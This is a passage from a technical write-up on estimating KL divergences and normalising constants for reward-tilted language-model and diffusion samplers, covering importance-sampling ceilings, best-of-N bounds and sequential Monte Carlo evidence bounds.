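The second formula comes from applying the identity for the amortisation error to the target itself, whose distance from itself is zero. Repeating both calculations over a range of λ traces the frontier without training a model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true values as n grows, provided the averages involved are finite.

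The estimators were tested with a 7-billion-parameter model responding to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and with a 1-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts. For values of λ between 0.05 and 5, the estimated gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 base outputs per prompt, and the KL estimate behaved similarly. Both settled more slowly when λ was small. The final frontiers, used to judge PPO, GRPO and best-of-N, were estimated from 10,000 outputs per prompt, with λ varied from 0.01 to 10.

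The figure of 1,000 outputs does not apply to other reward models at the same λ. The weights depend only on r/λ, so doubling every reward has the same effect on them as halving λ.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared frontiers estimated from different numbers of outputs. With 10 or 100 outputs per prompt, the estimated frontier had too little reward and ended at too low a KL. A batch of 100 that lacks response C but has the other responses in their usual proportions produces the same two errors.

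| λ | True KL(π*‖p) | True reward | Estimated KL | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 4.60 | 2.00 | 2.39 | 1.00 |

The estimated points lie below the true frontier and too far to the left. At 0.39 nats, for example, the true frontier reaches a reward of 0.53. Sampler A, with a reward of 0.425 at 0.402 nats, is within about 0.01 nats of the estimated frontier but 0.160 nats from the true one.

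### The ceiling at log n

Even when a batch does contain high-reward responses, its size limits the KL that it can show. By definition w̄_i = exp(r_i/λ)/(n·Ẑ). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r_i/λ = log w̄_i + log n + log Ẑ.

Multiply both sides by w̄_i and sum over the batch. The normalised weights add up to 1, so

(1/λ)·Σ w̄_i·r_i = Σ w̄_i·log w̄_i + log n + log Ẑ.

Subtracting log Ẑ turns the left-hand side into the KL estimate:

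D̂ = log n + Σ w̄_i·log w̄_i = log n − H,

where H is the entropy of the normalised weights. Entropy is never negative, so D̂ can never exceed log n. The ceiling is 6.91 nats for 1,000 outputs and 9.21 nats for 10,000, and each further factor of ten adds only 2.30 nats.

This is the entropy formula from the previous section, with samples drawn from the base model. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) traces the formula to 2008 work on adaptive sampling. It proves that the estimate converges to the true KL whenever the true KL is finite, and that the estimate's average exceeds the true value by less than log 2.

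As λ shrinks towards zero, all the weight moves to the highest-scoring response in the batch. H falls to zero and D̂ rises to log n, whatever the model and the reward, unless responses tie. If k responses tie for the highest reward, D̂ rises only to log(n/k). In the batch without C, about nine copies of B tie, so the estimated frontier stops at about 2.40 nats, while the true frontier continues to 4.61.

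The published frontiers of Monteiro Paes and colleagues end at 9.14 nats for the safety task and 7.96 for summarisation, compared with a ceiling of 9.21. If these endpoints are averages over prompts, the average H is 0.07 for safety and 1.25 for summarisation. The effective number of samples, measured by the exponential of H, is then about 1.1 for safety and 3.5 for summarisation. The estimate for a typical prompt at the far end of the safety frontier therefore depends almost entirely on one response out of 10,000. The endpoint of 9.14 reflects the number of outputs drawn, and the true KL at that λ could be much larger.

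Comparison with best-of-n shows that the estimated frontier is also too low at this end. When one response has all the weight, the estimated reward is the highest reward in the batch, which on average is the reward of best-of-n. But the KL of best-of-n from the base is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 8.21 nats for n = 10,000. Best-of-n therefore gets the same average reward about one nat closer to the base than the estimated frontier. This error in KL is not small, although the error in reward may be, because frontiers are often nearly flat there.

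A better estimator would not remove the difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that compute a lower bound on KL(a‖b) from n samples of b and must be correct with high confidence for every pair of distributions. They prove that such a method will almost always return less than log n, even when a is fully known.

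Their argument can be adapted to base outputs with known rewards. If a set of responses had a total base probability of 1/n and an enormous reward, the target would be the base model restricted to that set, and its KL from the base would be log n. A batch of n base outputs would miss the whole set about 37% of the time. No batch of n outputs can rule out such a set, so none can guarantee a KL above log n. A developer who knows the highest possible reward can sometimes do better.

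### How many base outputs are needed

KL(π*‖p) is the average of log(π*/p) over the target's outputs, so a typical target output is about exp(KL) times as probable under the target as under the base. The outputs that carry most of the target's probability therefore have a total base probability of about exp(−KL), so it takes roughly exp(KL) base samples to find one of them.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* formalises this reasoning as a theorem about normalising constants. Ẑ is close to Z with high probability if n is well above exp(KL), and is very likely to be too low if n is well below it. "Well" here means that log n differs from the KL by a few standard deviations of r/λ among the target's outputs. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) give the same threshold.

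In one illustration of the theorem, the base is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 samples. A calculation based on the variance of the weights, which the effective sample size measures, would give about 2.8 million samples. The threshold is only a rough guide, because one standard deviation of the log-ratio is 3.9 nats here, a factor of about 50 in either direction.

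The threshold is about 3.3 million outputs per prompt for a target 15 nats from the base, and about 10 trillion for one 30 nats away. With fewer outputs, log Ẑ can be off by several nats. Suppose r/λ is normally distributed under the base and the target is 20 nats away. Then log Z is 20 above the average of r/λ. The highest of 10,000 draws is typically about 24.4 above that average, and if it dominates the sum, log Ẑ is about 24.4 − 9.2 = 15.2 above the average. The other draws typically add less than one nat. Any amortisation error computed from this estimate would be four or five nats too small.

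### Recognising a failed estimate

The simplest check is to report H = log n − D̂ for every prompt. A value near zero means the estimate is close to its ceiling, log n. An average over prompts can hide this. If half the prompts have a true KL of 2 nats and the other half 14, the true average is 8. With 10,000 outputs, the estimated average would be about 5.6 at most. This looks well below the ceiling of log 10,000 ≈ 9.21, even though half the prompts are at the ceiling.

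Another check is to repeat the calculation on a tenth of the outputs. An estimate at the ceiling drops by 2.30 nats, while one that has converged barely changes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the frontiers from 1,000 and 10,000 outputs nearly coincided over most of the KL range, and concluded that about 1,000 outputs are enough. That comparison cannot support the part of the frontier above 6.91 nats, because estimates from 1,000 outputs cannot exceed that value. Comparing the estimates at each λ is also better than comparing whole curves. The point for a given λ can move along the frontier without changing the curve's shape, and the amortisation error depends on the point for the developer's own λ.

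In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that an estimated KL is a poor check on the sampling that produced it. They suggest drawing many batches of size n, recording the largest normalised weight in each, and accepting n only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the worked example with n = 100, the largest normalised weight is about 0.05 in a batch without C, but the average over many batches is 0.16 because most batches contain C.

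Trained samplers can also be used to check these estimates. Their evidence lower bounds can show that an estimate of log Z is too low, as described earlier, and a sampler clearly above the estimated frontier shows that the frontier is too low. In the batch without C, the highest reward on the estimated frontier at 0.242 nats from the base is 0.34, but a sampler on the true frontier would have a reward of 0.425 at that distance.

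The checks that use only base outputs can all fail together. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example, shown here with a million outputs that are equally likely under the base. The target puts half its probability on one output and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A batch of 1,000 almost always misses the special output, so every weight is the same and D̂ is zero, although the true KL is 6.2 nats. The checks still pass, because D̂ is far below the ceiling, smaller batches give the same estimate as larger ones, and the largest normalised weight is only 0.001. The batch also exceeds exp(6.2), which is about 500, but that threshold is unreliable here because the log-ratio varies so widely among the target's outputs.

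Hard problems with a right-or-wrong reward can produce the same pattern. If the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a batch of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no correct answer. The estimated KL and gain are then zero at every λ, although the true KL approaches 11.5 nats as λ shrinks. An estimate of exactly zero on a hard problem is therefore a warning sign. A single correct answer from a trained sampler or a person shows that the batch missed correct answers.

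## Samplers whose output probabilities cannot be computed

The estimators of KL(q‖p) described so far all need q(y), the probability of the response y that the sampler has just produced. A fine-tuned language model computes this probability as it generates y, but best-of-N does not. Its probability of returning y depends on how y's reward ranks among all the responses the base model could have written, and computing that rank requires a sum over all of them. Methods that draw several candidates and pick one at random have the same problem. So do many diffusion samplers, because they can reach the same image through many different sequences of intermediate steps.

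These samplers do produce a longer record whose probability is easier to handle, such as a pool of candidates or a sequence of half-finished images. Write ω for the record and y for the output taken from it. If the sampler and the base process take the output from the record by the same rule, then

KL(q(ω)‖p(ω)) = KL(q(y)‖p(y)) + E_q[KL(q(ω|y)‖p(ω|y))].

The last term cannot be negative, so the KL between records is an upper bound on the KL between outputs. This is the data-processing inequality, and most of the results below apply it to some kind of record.

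### The best-of-N formula

Suppose first that no two responses have the same reward and that no single response is at all likely. Give each base response a rank u, the probability that a fresh base response scores lower. The ranks of base responses are then uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns the highest of N such ranks, which is below u with probability u^N and so has density N·u^(N−1). The base density is 1, so the log-ratio is log N + (N − 1)·log u. Under best-of-N, log u averages −1/N, which gives

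KL(q‖p) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, and for N = 1,000 it is only 5.91. The same ranks give KL(p‖q) = N − 1 − log N in the opposite direction, which is about 12.2 nats for N = 16. This divergence is larger because best-of-16 hardly ever returns the low-scoring responses that the base model often writes.

The first formula is only an upper bound for language models, although many papers used it as an exact result. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed this. Its simplest counterexample to exactness has two equally likely outputs with different rewards. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so its KL from the base never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

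*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) explains the gap using the data processing inequality. The formula is the KL between ranks. It is exact if each rank belongs to a different response, because no information is then lost in passing from ranks to responses. A response with substantial probability covers an interval of ranks, and returning the response discards the position within that interval.

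In the worked example, response A covers every rank from 0 to 0.9. Best-of-16 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.185, 0.666 and 0.149, which is 1.44 nats from the base, not the 1.84 given by the formula. Beirami and colleagues point out that published reward–KL curves based on the formula are therefore conservative, since best-of-N achieves its reward at a smaller KL from the base than they show. The error also affects the computed distance to the target. At λ = 0.5, best-of-16 is 0.262 nats from the target, but the identity gives 0.656 when the formula's value is used for KL(q‖p).

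### Likely responses and tied rewards

Beirami and colleagues prove that, with distinct rewards, the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the base model's highest probability for any single response. For N = 16 the multiplier is 480, so if no response is more likely than one in 100,000, the error is below 0.005 nats. Long responses usually meet this condition easily, but short answers may not. In tests with Gemma 9B, a language model from Google, the formula was already loose at N ≈ 20 for questions such as what the capital of France is.

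Their tighter estimator uses ε, the base probability of the response that best-of-N returned:

d_N(ε) = (1 − ε)^N·[log N + (N − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + (1 − (1 − ε)^N)·log((1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε).

This expression is the exact KL in the simple case where the best response has probability ε and every other response is extremely unlikely. The first part covers pools without the best response, and the second covers pools that contain it. In general, putting the best response's probability into d_N gives a proven upper bound on the KL. But developers seldom know which response is best, so the practical version uses the probability of the response the sampler returned and averages over many runs.

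Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is also an upper bound. They have no proof, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. In the worked example, the average for N = 16 is 1.47 nats, close to the true 1.44. Single values range from 0.11 when the sampler returns A to 1.83 when it returns C, so the estimate needs repeated runs.

This estimator also assumes that rewards are distinct, so it can be wrong when rewards tie. Suppose the reward marks answers right or wrong, the base model is right half the time, and there are millions of ways to write a right answer. Every ε is then tiny, and d_16(ε) is about 1.84. But if best-of-16 breaks ties at random, it keeps the base model's proportions among right answers and changes only how often the answer is right, so the true KL is 0.69 nats.

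The remedy is to work with reward levels instead of single responses. Let F be the share of base responses scoring at or below y, and F⁻ the share scoring strictly below. With random tie-breaking,

q(y)/p(y) = (F^N − F⁻^N) / (F − F⁻).

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* uses this ratio, in an equivalent form, to evaluate best-of-N on models whose token probabilities are hidden. Counting over a stored pool of base outputs gives both shares. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over best-of-N's outputs then estimates KL(q‖p) without response probabilities. The counts are least reliable near the top of the ranking, where best-of-N's outputs lie, so the pool should be much larger than N.

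A related sampler draws from the base model until a response reaches a chosen reward, then returns that response. If a share v of base responses reach that reward, the sampler's KL from the base is log(1/v). Beirami and colleagues show that the number of draws alone gives an unbiased estimate of this KL. If the sampler stops at draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero when M = 1. For example, stopping at the fifth draw gives an estimate of 2.08 nats.

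### Soft best-of-N

Best-of-N always returns the top candidate, so it does not depend on λ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a version that approximates the target for a given λ. It draws N responses from the base model, computes exp(r/λ) for each, divides each value by the total, and returns one candidate at random with those probabilities. With N = 1, it samples from the base model. As N grows, its output distribution approaches the target, and as λ shrinks towards zero, the method becomes best-of-N.

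The table gives exact values for the worked example with λ = 0.5.

| Sampler | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from base | KL(q‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.527 |
| Soft best-of-2 | 0.830 | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.190 | 0.023 | 0.391 |
| Soft best-of-16 | 0.568 | 0.326 | 0.106 | 0.538 | 0.409 | 0.080 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.185 | 0.666 | 0.149 | 0.963 | 1.441 | 0.262 |
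| Target | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.832 | 0.917 | 0 |

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that soft best-of-N's distance to the target shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It also gives a three-output example where ordinary best-of-N does not come close to the target's family until N is about 50, while the soft version stays close to the frontier if λ is not too small.

The probability of each output again cannot be computed for real text, because it is an average over every pool that could have contained the response. Phan and colleagues bound the KL from the base using the weights that the sampler has already computed. Their estimate for one pool is D̂ = log N − H, where H is the entropy of the weights. The same formula estimates KL(π*‖p) from base outputs, but here N is the sampler's own pool size, and the bound applies to the average of D̂ over many pools.

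The record in this case is the pool together with the position of the chosen candidate. Compare the sampler with a process that draws the same kind of pool and chooses a position uniformly, which produces ordinary base outputs. The KL between the two records is exactly the average of D̂. By data processing,

KL(q‖p) ≤ E[D̂].

Phan and colleagues also prove that KL(q‖p) ≤ KL(π*‖p), so soft best-of-N is never further from the base than its target is. Best-of-16 in the table, however, is further from the base than the target is. The proof shows that resampling from a finite pool brings every ratio q/p closer to a common value than the corresponding ratio π*/p.

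The average of D̂ can exceed KL(π*‖p), but by less than log 2. Phan and colleagues prove this by splitting the KL between records into a part from the chosen response, which is at most KL(π*‖p), and a part from the rest of the pool, which is at most log(2N/(N + 1)). The log 2 bound is probably larger than necessary, since the excess never went above 0.15 nats in their searches, which included a million random pairs of distributions.

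### How tight the bounds are

For soft best-of-16 in the worked example, the sampler's KL from the base is 0.409 nats, the average of D̂ is 0.480 and KL(π*‖p) is 0.917. An earlier guarantee, from Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, gives 2.53. It applies when rewards lie between 0 and R_max:

KL(q‖p) ≤ log(N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R_max/λ))).

This guarantee needs no samples, but it uses only the range of the reward, so it is the same whether high-reward responses are common or rare under the base. It approaches R_max/λ as N grows, which is 4 in the example, and log N as λ shrinks. Aminian and colleagues note that the log N limit is weaker than the best-of-N formula. Phan and colleagues prove that D̂ is below the guarantee for every pool when rewards are bounded, so the average of D̂ is never a worse bound.

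They compared the bounds on a problem with eight possible outputs, small enough to calculate the sampler's probabilities exactly. They kept the base model fixed and used four reward functions to move the high rewards from its likely outputs to its rare ones. For each setting of λ and N, they estimated the average of D̂ from 50,000 candidate pools, and it stayed close to the exact KL. The bounded-reward guarantee was the same for all four reward functions, although the true KL was much larger when the rewarded outputs were rare. Another eight-output example confirmed that the average of D̂ can exceed the target's KL, KL(π*‖p). At N = 6, the average was 0.603 nats and the target's KL was 0.559.

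Averaging over 50,000 pools for every prompt is impractical. Phan and colleagues found that, in the cases they tried, 16 pools were enough for a reliable upper bound and 64 were enough to follow the average closely. Rare high-reward responses can require more. In the worked example with N = 16, D̂ has a standard deviation of about 0.44 between pools, so an average over 16 pools has a standard error of 0.11. The bound exceeds the true KL by only 0.07, so the estimate will often fall below the true KL. In about 8% of 16-pool runs, no pool contains C and the estimate is near 0.31.

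Estimating the ratio q/p directly gives a companion lower bound on KL(q‖p). One can place a response y that the sampler returned among N − 1 fresh base responses and calculate the probability that the sampler would choose y from that pool. N times this probability is an unbiased estimate of q(y)/p(y). Averaging the estimate over several fresh pools reduces the noise, but the logarithm of the average is still too low on average, so the mean logarithm over many returned responses estimates a lower bound on the KL divergence.

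In a test with 1,000 possible outputs and N = 64, the sampler's KL was about 1.895 nats, the average of D̂ was 1.969, and the target's KL was 1.994. For the same number of base draws, the lower estimate varied far more from run to run than the upper one. The upper bound is therefore the better choice when few base draws are available, and the lower one mainly shows how loose the upper bound is. Sequential Monte Carlo, which resamples unfinished responses, has its own bounds, which require samples from the target.

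### Close to the base but far from the target

These results give upper bounds on a sampler's distance from the base, but a sampler can meet those bounds by hardly moving. Soft best-of-2, for example, is 0.023 nats from the base and 0.391 nats from its target.

The failure is worse when the target is far away. Neither version of best-of-N can make a response more than N times as probable as it is under the base, since each of the N candidates has only the base probability of being that response. It follows that

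KL(π*‖q) ≥ KL(π*‖p) − log N.

If the target is 15 nats from the base, soft best-of-10,000 is at least 5.8 nats from the target in this direction. Its KL from the base is at most log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, so it would appear to meet a KL budget of 10.

For ordinary best-of-N, the distance from the base depends on the order of the rewards but not on their size. Suppose the reward for C in the worked example rises from 2 to 4. Best-of-16 still returns the same responses with the same probabilities, so it stays 1.44 nats from the base. But the target now gives C a probability of 0.95, and best-of-16's distance from the target rises from 0.26 to 2.37 nats.

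Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, find that when rewards are distinct, best-of-N matches the target exactly only if the base model's rewards have a maximum and their shortfalls from it follow an exponential distribution. By their formula, the mean shortfall must be λ(N − 1). There is no reason to expect a reward model to produce this distribution, and a finite set of outputs cannot produce it exactly.

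They also prove a more encouraging result for long sequences, assuming that each token depends on a limited context and that the reward is a sum of local terms. If N grows exponentially with length, KL(q‖π*) divided by the length tends to zero. KL(q‖π*) itself can still grow. For example, a KL of 0.1 times the square root of the length is consistent with the theorem and reaches 3.2 nats at 1,000 tokens.

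If log Z is known, an upper bound on KL(q‖p) does give an upper bound on the amortisation error. For soft best-of-16, using the bound of 0.480 in the identity instead of the true KL(q‖p) of 0.409 gives a distance from the target of at most 0.151 nats, compared with a true value of 0.080. If log Z is estimated from base outputs, the result may no longer be an upper bound, because the estimate tends to be too low. This lowers the computed distance and can offset the increase from using the bound on KL(q‖p).

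### Diffusion paths

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. In the usual random version, each step draws the next image from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network and whose variance σ_t² is fixed in advance, so the probability density of a step is easy to compute. The density of the final image is hard to compute because it is an integral over every path that could end at that image.

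If the fine-tuned model and the base start from the same noise and use the same variances, the KL between their paths is

Σ_t E_q[‖μ_q(x_t) − μ_p(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²)],

where x_t is the image at step t of the fine-tuned model's path and μ_q and μ_p are the two networks' means for the next step. A developer can run the fine-tuned model, evaluate both networks at each step and add up the terms. By data processing, the total is at least the KL between final images.

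By the chain rule, this bound exceeds the KL between the two models' image distributions by the average KL between their distributions over paths that end at the same image. The excess is zero only if the models have the same distribution over paths to each image and differ only in how often they produce it.

A two-step sampler in one dimension shows how the path KL can exceed the KL between outputs. The base model draws x₁ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the output from one with mean x₁ and variance 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model shifts the first mean to 1 and keeps the second step the same. The path KL is 0.5 nats, but the KL between outputs is only 0.25 nats because the noise in the second step partly hides the shift. If the fine-tuned model also subtracts 1 from the mean in the second step, the path KL doubles to 1 nat, but the KL between outputs falls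 to zero because the two shifts cancel.

Small step variances make the bound even looser because σ_t² is in the denominator. If the samplers add no noise after the start, a difference between their paths usually makes the path KL infinite, even if their outputs overlap almost completely. For some deterministic samplers, one can compute the output density separately by tracking how each step stretches or compresses the space, but this takes extra computation.

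The path KL also bounds the amortisation error. Multiply the base probability of each path by exp(r/λ) for its final image, and divide by Z. This is a target over paths, its final images follow π*, and its normalising constant is the same Z. Consequently,

KL(q‖π*) ≤ log Z − E_q[r]/λ + KL(path q‖path p).

The bound is exact at this target over paths. Training may be unable to reach the target, because reweighting paths by reward also changes the distribution of the starting noise, which most samplers keep fixed. This problem does not arise if the starting noise is independent of the final image.

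A small path KL, like a small D̂, limits only the distance from the base. Guidance, which pushes each denoising step towards higher reward, can fail to sample from the intended target even in simple mixtures, according to earlier work cited by Moitra and colleagues. They construct a sampler with a guarantee in Wasserstein distance for convex rewards that depend on only a few directions in the data. This guarantee does not translate into KL, which can be infinite between two distributions that differ by a tiny displacement.

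### Which distribution the logged probabilities describe

Even an ordinary language model can be in this position if the software that generates its text changes the distribution. Temperature τ raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales, so values of τ below 1 favour likely tokens. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Developers also often generate text with a fast inference engine and train with different software, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same weights because they round differently.

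| Logged probability | Distribution it describes |
|---|---|
| Before temperature and truncation | The unmodified model |
| After temperature only | A sampler with that temperature and no truncation |
| After both | The distribution that the engine sampled from |
| Recomputed by the training software | That software's version of the model, at the settings it applied |

Let s be the distribution that produced the text, q the distribution whose probabilities were logged, and p the base model. Averaging log(q/p) over the text gives KL(s‖p) − KL(s‖q), as it does when responses come from an older model. This average therefore understates the served sampler's KL divergence from the base model by KL(s‖q).

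This error can be large. If truncation removes 2% of the probability at every position, KL(s‖q) is −log 0.98 ≈ 0.020 nats per token, or 10.1 nats over 500 tokens. Temperature has a similar effect. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 0.879 and 0.121, which adds 0.022 nats, or 10.9 nats over 500 such choices. A developer who has the full next-token distribution can make both corrections exactly and with little compute, because applying the same temperature and truncation to it gives the served probability of each token.

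A mismatch between engines is harder to correct because no setting describes it. Its size can be measured by scoring the sampled tokens with both programs and averaging log(s/q), where s is the engine's probability after all its settings are applied. In the measurements from *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* described earlier, the average log-weight reached −0.15 per token, which corresponds to a KL(s‖q) of 0.15 nats per token, or 15 nats over 100 tokens at the same rate. The model had also changed since it generated the text, so not all of this divergence can be attributed to the engine.

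To isolate the serving engine's effect, one can run the unchanged base model through it at temperature 1 without truncation and compare the engine's logged probabilities with the training software's probabilities for the same tokens. The average log-ratio would be zero if the two programs agreed. A result of 0.01 nats per token would mean that a 500-token response appears to have moved 5 nats from the base model before any training. Computing both sets of probabilities with the training software would give exactly zero and hide the mismatch.

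## Checks that use samples from the target

A batch from the sampler rarely contains the responses that the sampler has lost, and a batch from the base model can lack the responses that contribute most to Z. Samples from the target avoid both problems because a group of responses with a share m of the target's probability makes up, on average, a share m of the samples, whatever the sampler does. Target samples can also reveal losses that a search of the target misses. In Xu's example, the search finds only one of two equally likely peaks, so the estimated missing mass is zero even though the sampler is missing half the target. Five target samples would have a 97% chance of including a response from the other peak.

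### The evidence upper bound

The importance weight from earlier, w = p·exp(r/λ)/q, equals Z·π*/q. Averaging its logarithm over target samples therefore gives

E_π*[log w] = log Z + KL(π*‖q).

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average, the evidence upper bound, is at least log Z. The evidence lower bound averages the same quantity over the sampler's outputs and equals log Z − KL(q‖π*). Subtracting one from the other removes log Z:

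E_π*[log w] − E_q[log w] = KL(π*‖q) + KL(q‖π*).

log Z lies between the two bounds, and the gap between the bounds is the sum of the divergences in both directions. If the gap is 0.1 nats, neither divergence exceeds 0.1 nats.

In the worked example log Z is 0.747, and the bounds are as follows.

| Distribution | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.220 | 1.665 | 1.445 |
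| Sampler A with C at 10⁻⁶ | 0.448 | 3.75 | 3.30 |
| Sampler B | 0.448 | 1.185 | 0.737 |

Unlike the lower bound, the upper bound easily separates the two samplers, and it needs few samples to do so. A thousand outputs from the modified sampler A almost never include response C, while ten target samples include it 95% of the time. C has a log-weight of 13.2, compared with 0.448 for A and B.

Smaller omissions take more samples to detect. A 95% chance of seeing a group that has a share m of the target's probability requires about 3/m target samples, or 300 if the share is 1%.

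The calculation also needs q's probability for responses that q did not generate. A language model can compute this in one pass, but if q uses truncated decoding and a target sample contains a token that the truncation rule excludes, q gives the sample probability zero and the bound is infinite. Suppose the rule removes tokens that carry 2% of the target's probability at each position. Almost every 500-token target sample would then contain an excluded token. The infinite bound is correct for the truncated sampler, but it doesn't show how well training worked. The untruncated probabilities are more useful for that.

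### Where target samples come from

The simplest way to get samples from the target is rejection sampling, which keeps each base response with probability exp((r − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The share kept is Z/exp(r_max/λ), which in the worked example is 2.111/54.6 ≈ 3.9%.

The acceptance rate falls quickly as the target moves away from the base. The ratio π*/p is never more than exp(r_max/λ)/Z, so the acceptance rate is at most exp(−KL(π*‖p)). A target 15 nats from the base needs at least 3.3 million generations per sample on average. Capping the number of attempts and dropping prompts with no accepted samples would bias the result towards prompts whose targets are close to the base.

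Rejection sampling also depends on knowing r_max. Suppose a developer has never seen response C and sets r_max to 1. The rule then gives C an acceptance probability above 1, so in practice the sampler always keeps it. The acceptance rate rises to 22%, which makes the procedure look more efficient, but C makes up only 4.5% of the kept responses instead of 26%.

Exact samples take less computation to get when the target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the distribution of a hidden quantity given an observation. Zhao and colleagues use the example of infilling, where a model must write the missing text before a given ending. They let the base model write 25 tokens, then treat the last 10 as the observation and the first 15 as the answer. Because the base model produced both parts together, the first 15 tokens are an exact sample from the posterior given that ending. This takes one generation,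 but it gives only one sample per ending and can't provide an exact sample for an ending that a person chose or wrote.

The third source, common in physics, is a long run of a conventional sampling algorithm. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) uses reference samples from the Swendsen–Wang algorithm, a standard method for lattice models of magnets. The run discarded its first 65,536 steps, then continued for 16.8 million more and saved one sample every 1,024 steps, for a total of 16,384.

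Such a run is a sound reference only if it has visited every important region in the right proportions. A run that never reached response C would return only responses A and B. On those samples, sampler A's upper bound would equal its lower bound of 0.448, so the gap would be zero.

### Sequential Monte Carlo with estimates of future reward

Even with target samples, separating the two divergences requires an accurate estimate of log Z, which often can't be obtained from base-model outputs. Sequential Monte Carlo improves the estimate by weighting responses while they are still incomplete. Zhao and colleagues use a version with twist functions. A twist ψ(y_≤t) is a learned estimate of the average of exp(r/λ) over the base model's possible completions of the text y_≤t.

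The algorithm keeps K partial responses and repeats three steps.

1. Add a token to each partial response, drawn from some proposal distribution s.
2. Give each a weight w_t = [p(y_t | y_<t)/s(y_t | y_<t)] · [ψ(y_≤t)/ψ(y_<t)].
3. Draw K partial responses from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to weight, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

At the last token, the actual value of exp(r/λ) replaces the twist. The product of the average weights at every step gives an estimate Ẑ. It is unbiased even if the twists are poor, because each intermediate twist appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Good twists reduce its variance.

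The twists also define a sampler that needs no resampling. It draws each token with probability proportional to p·ψ, which a language model can compute over its whole vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues train the twists with a contrastive loss, which raises ψ on the openings of target samples and lowers it on openings to which the current twists give too much weight. If exact target samples are unavailable, they use weighted samples from the algorithm instead.

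### An upper bound from one exact sample

The average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs is a lower bound on log Z, by the same argument as for base outputs. Zhao and colleagues contributed a matching upper bound that needs one exact target sample per run. They place the exact sample in one of the K positions, keep it through every resampling step, and run the other positions as usual.

Any complete record of tokens and resampling choices is Ẑ/Z times as probable under this modified procedure as under the ordinary one. Taking logarithms and averaging over modified runs gives

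E_modified[log Ẑ] = log Z + KL(modified‖ordinary).

The average over ordinary runs is log Z − KL(ordinary‖modified). A response is only part of the record, so the gap between the bounds is an upper limit on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the algorithm's response distribution and the target.

The same construction works without resampling or twists. We draw one response from the target and K − 1 from the base model, then take the logarithm of the average weight. The table shows the expected values in the worked example.

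| K | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 1.665 | 1.445 |
| 10 | 0.543 | 0.992 | 0.449 |
| 100 | 0.714 | 0.781 | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 0.744 | 0.751 | 0.007 |

For harder targets, the upper bound falls slowly as samples are added. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that using K samples instead of one lowers the bound by at most log K. If the target is 20 nats from the base, 10,000 samples leave the upper bound at least 10.8 nats above log Z. This is still better than using base outputs alone, because the wide gap between the bounds shows that the estimate of log Z is imprecise.

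### Experiments with small language models

Zhao and colleagues first tried the bounds on a rare event. The base model was TinyStories, a small network trained on simple children's stories. The target was the base model restricted to ten-token continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Importance sampling from the base model usually found no qualifying text, so its lower bound was very loose. Adding learned twists and resampling eventually brought the two bounds together. Drawing tokens from the twisted proposal brought them together with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and resampling then made little difference.

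They then used the bounds to measure both directions of KL for trained samplers, including those trained with PPO, which minimises KL(q‖π*), and distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimises KL(π*‖q). Each table cell gives KL(q‖π*) followed by KL(π*‖q), in nats.

| Task | PPO | DPG | Contrastive twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories, 20 tokens | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 1.11 / 1.07 |
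| One-star reviews, 10 tokens | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.47 |
| Infilling, 15 tokens before a 10-token ending | 19.37 / 14.07 | 13.27 / 4.90 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Infilling, 2 tokens before a 1-token ending | 0.52 / 1.09 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.47 / 0.25 |

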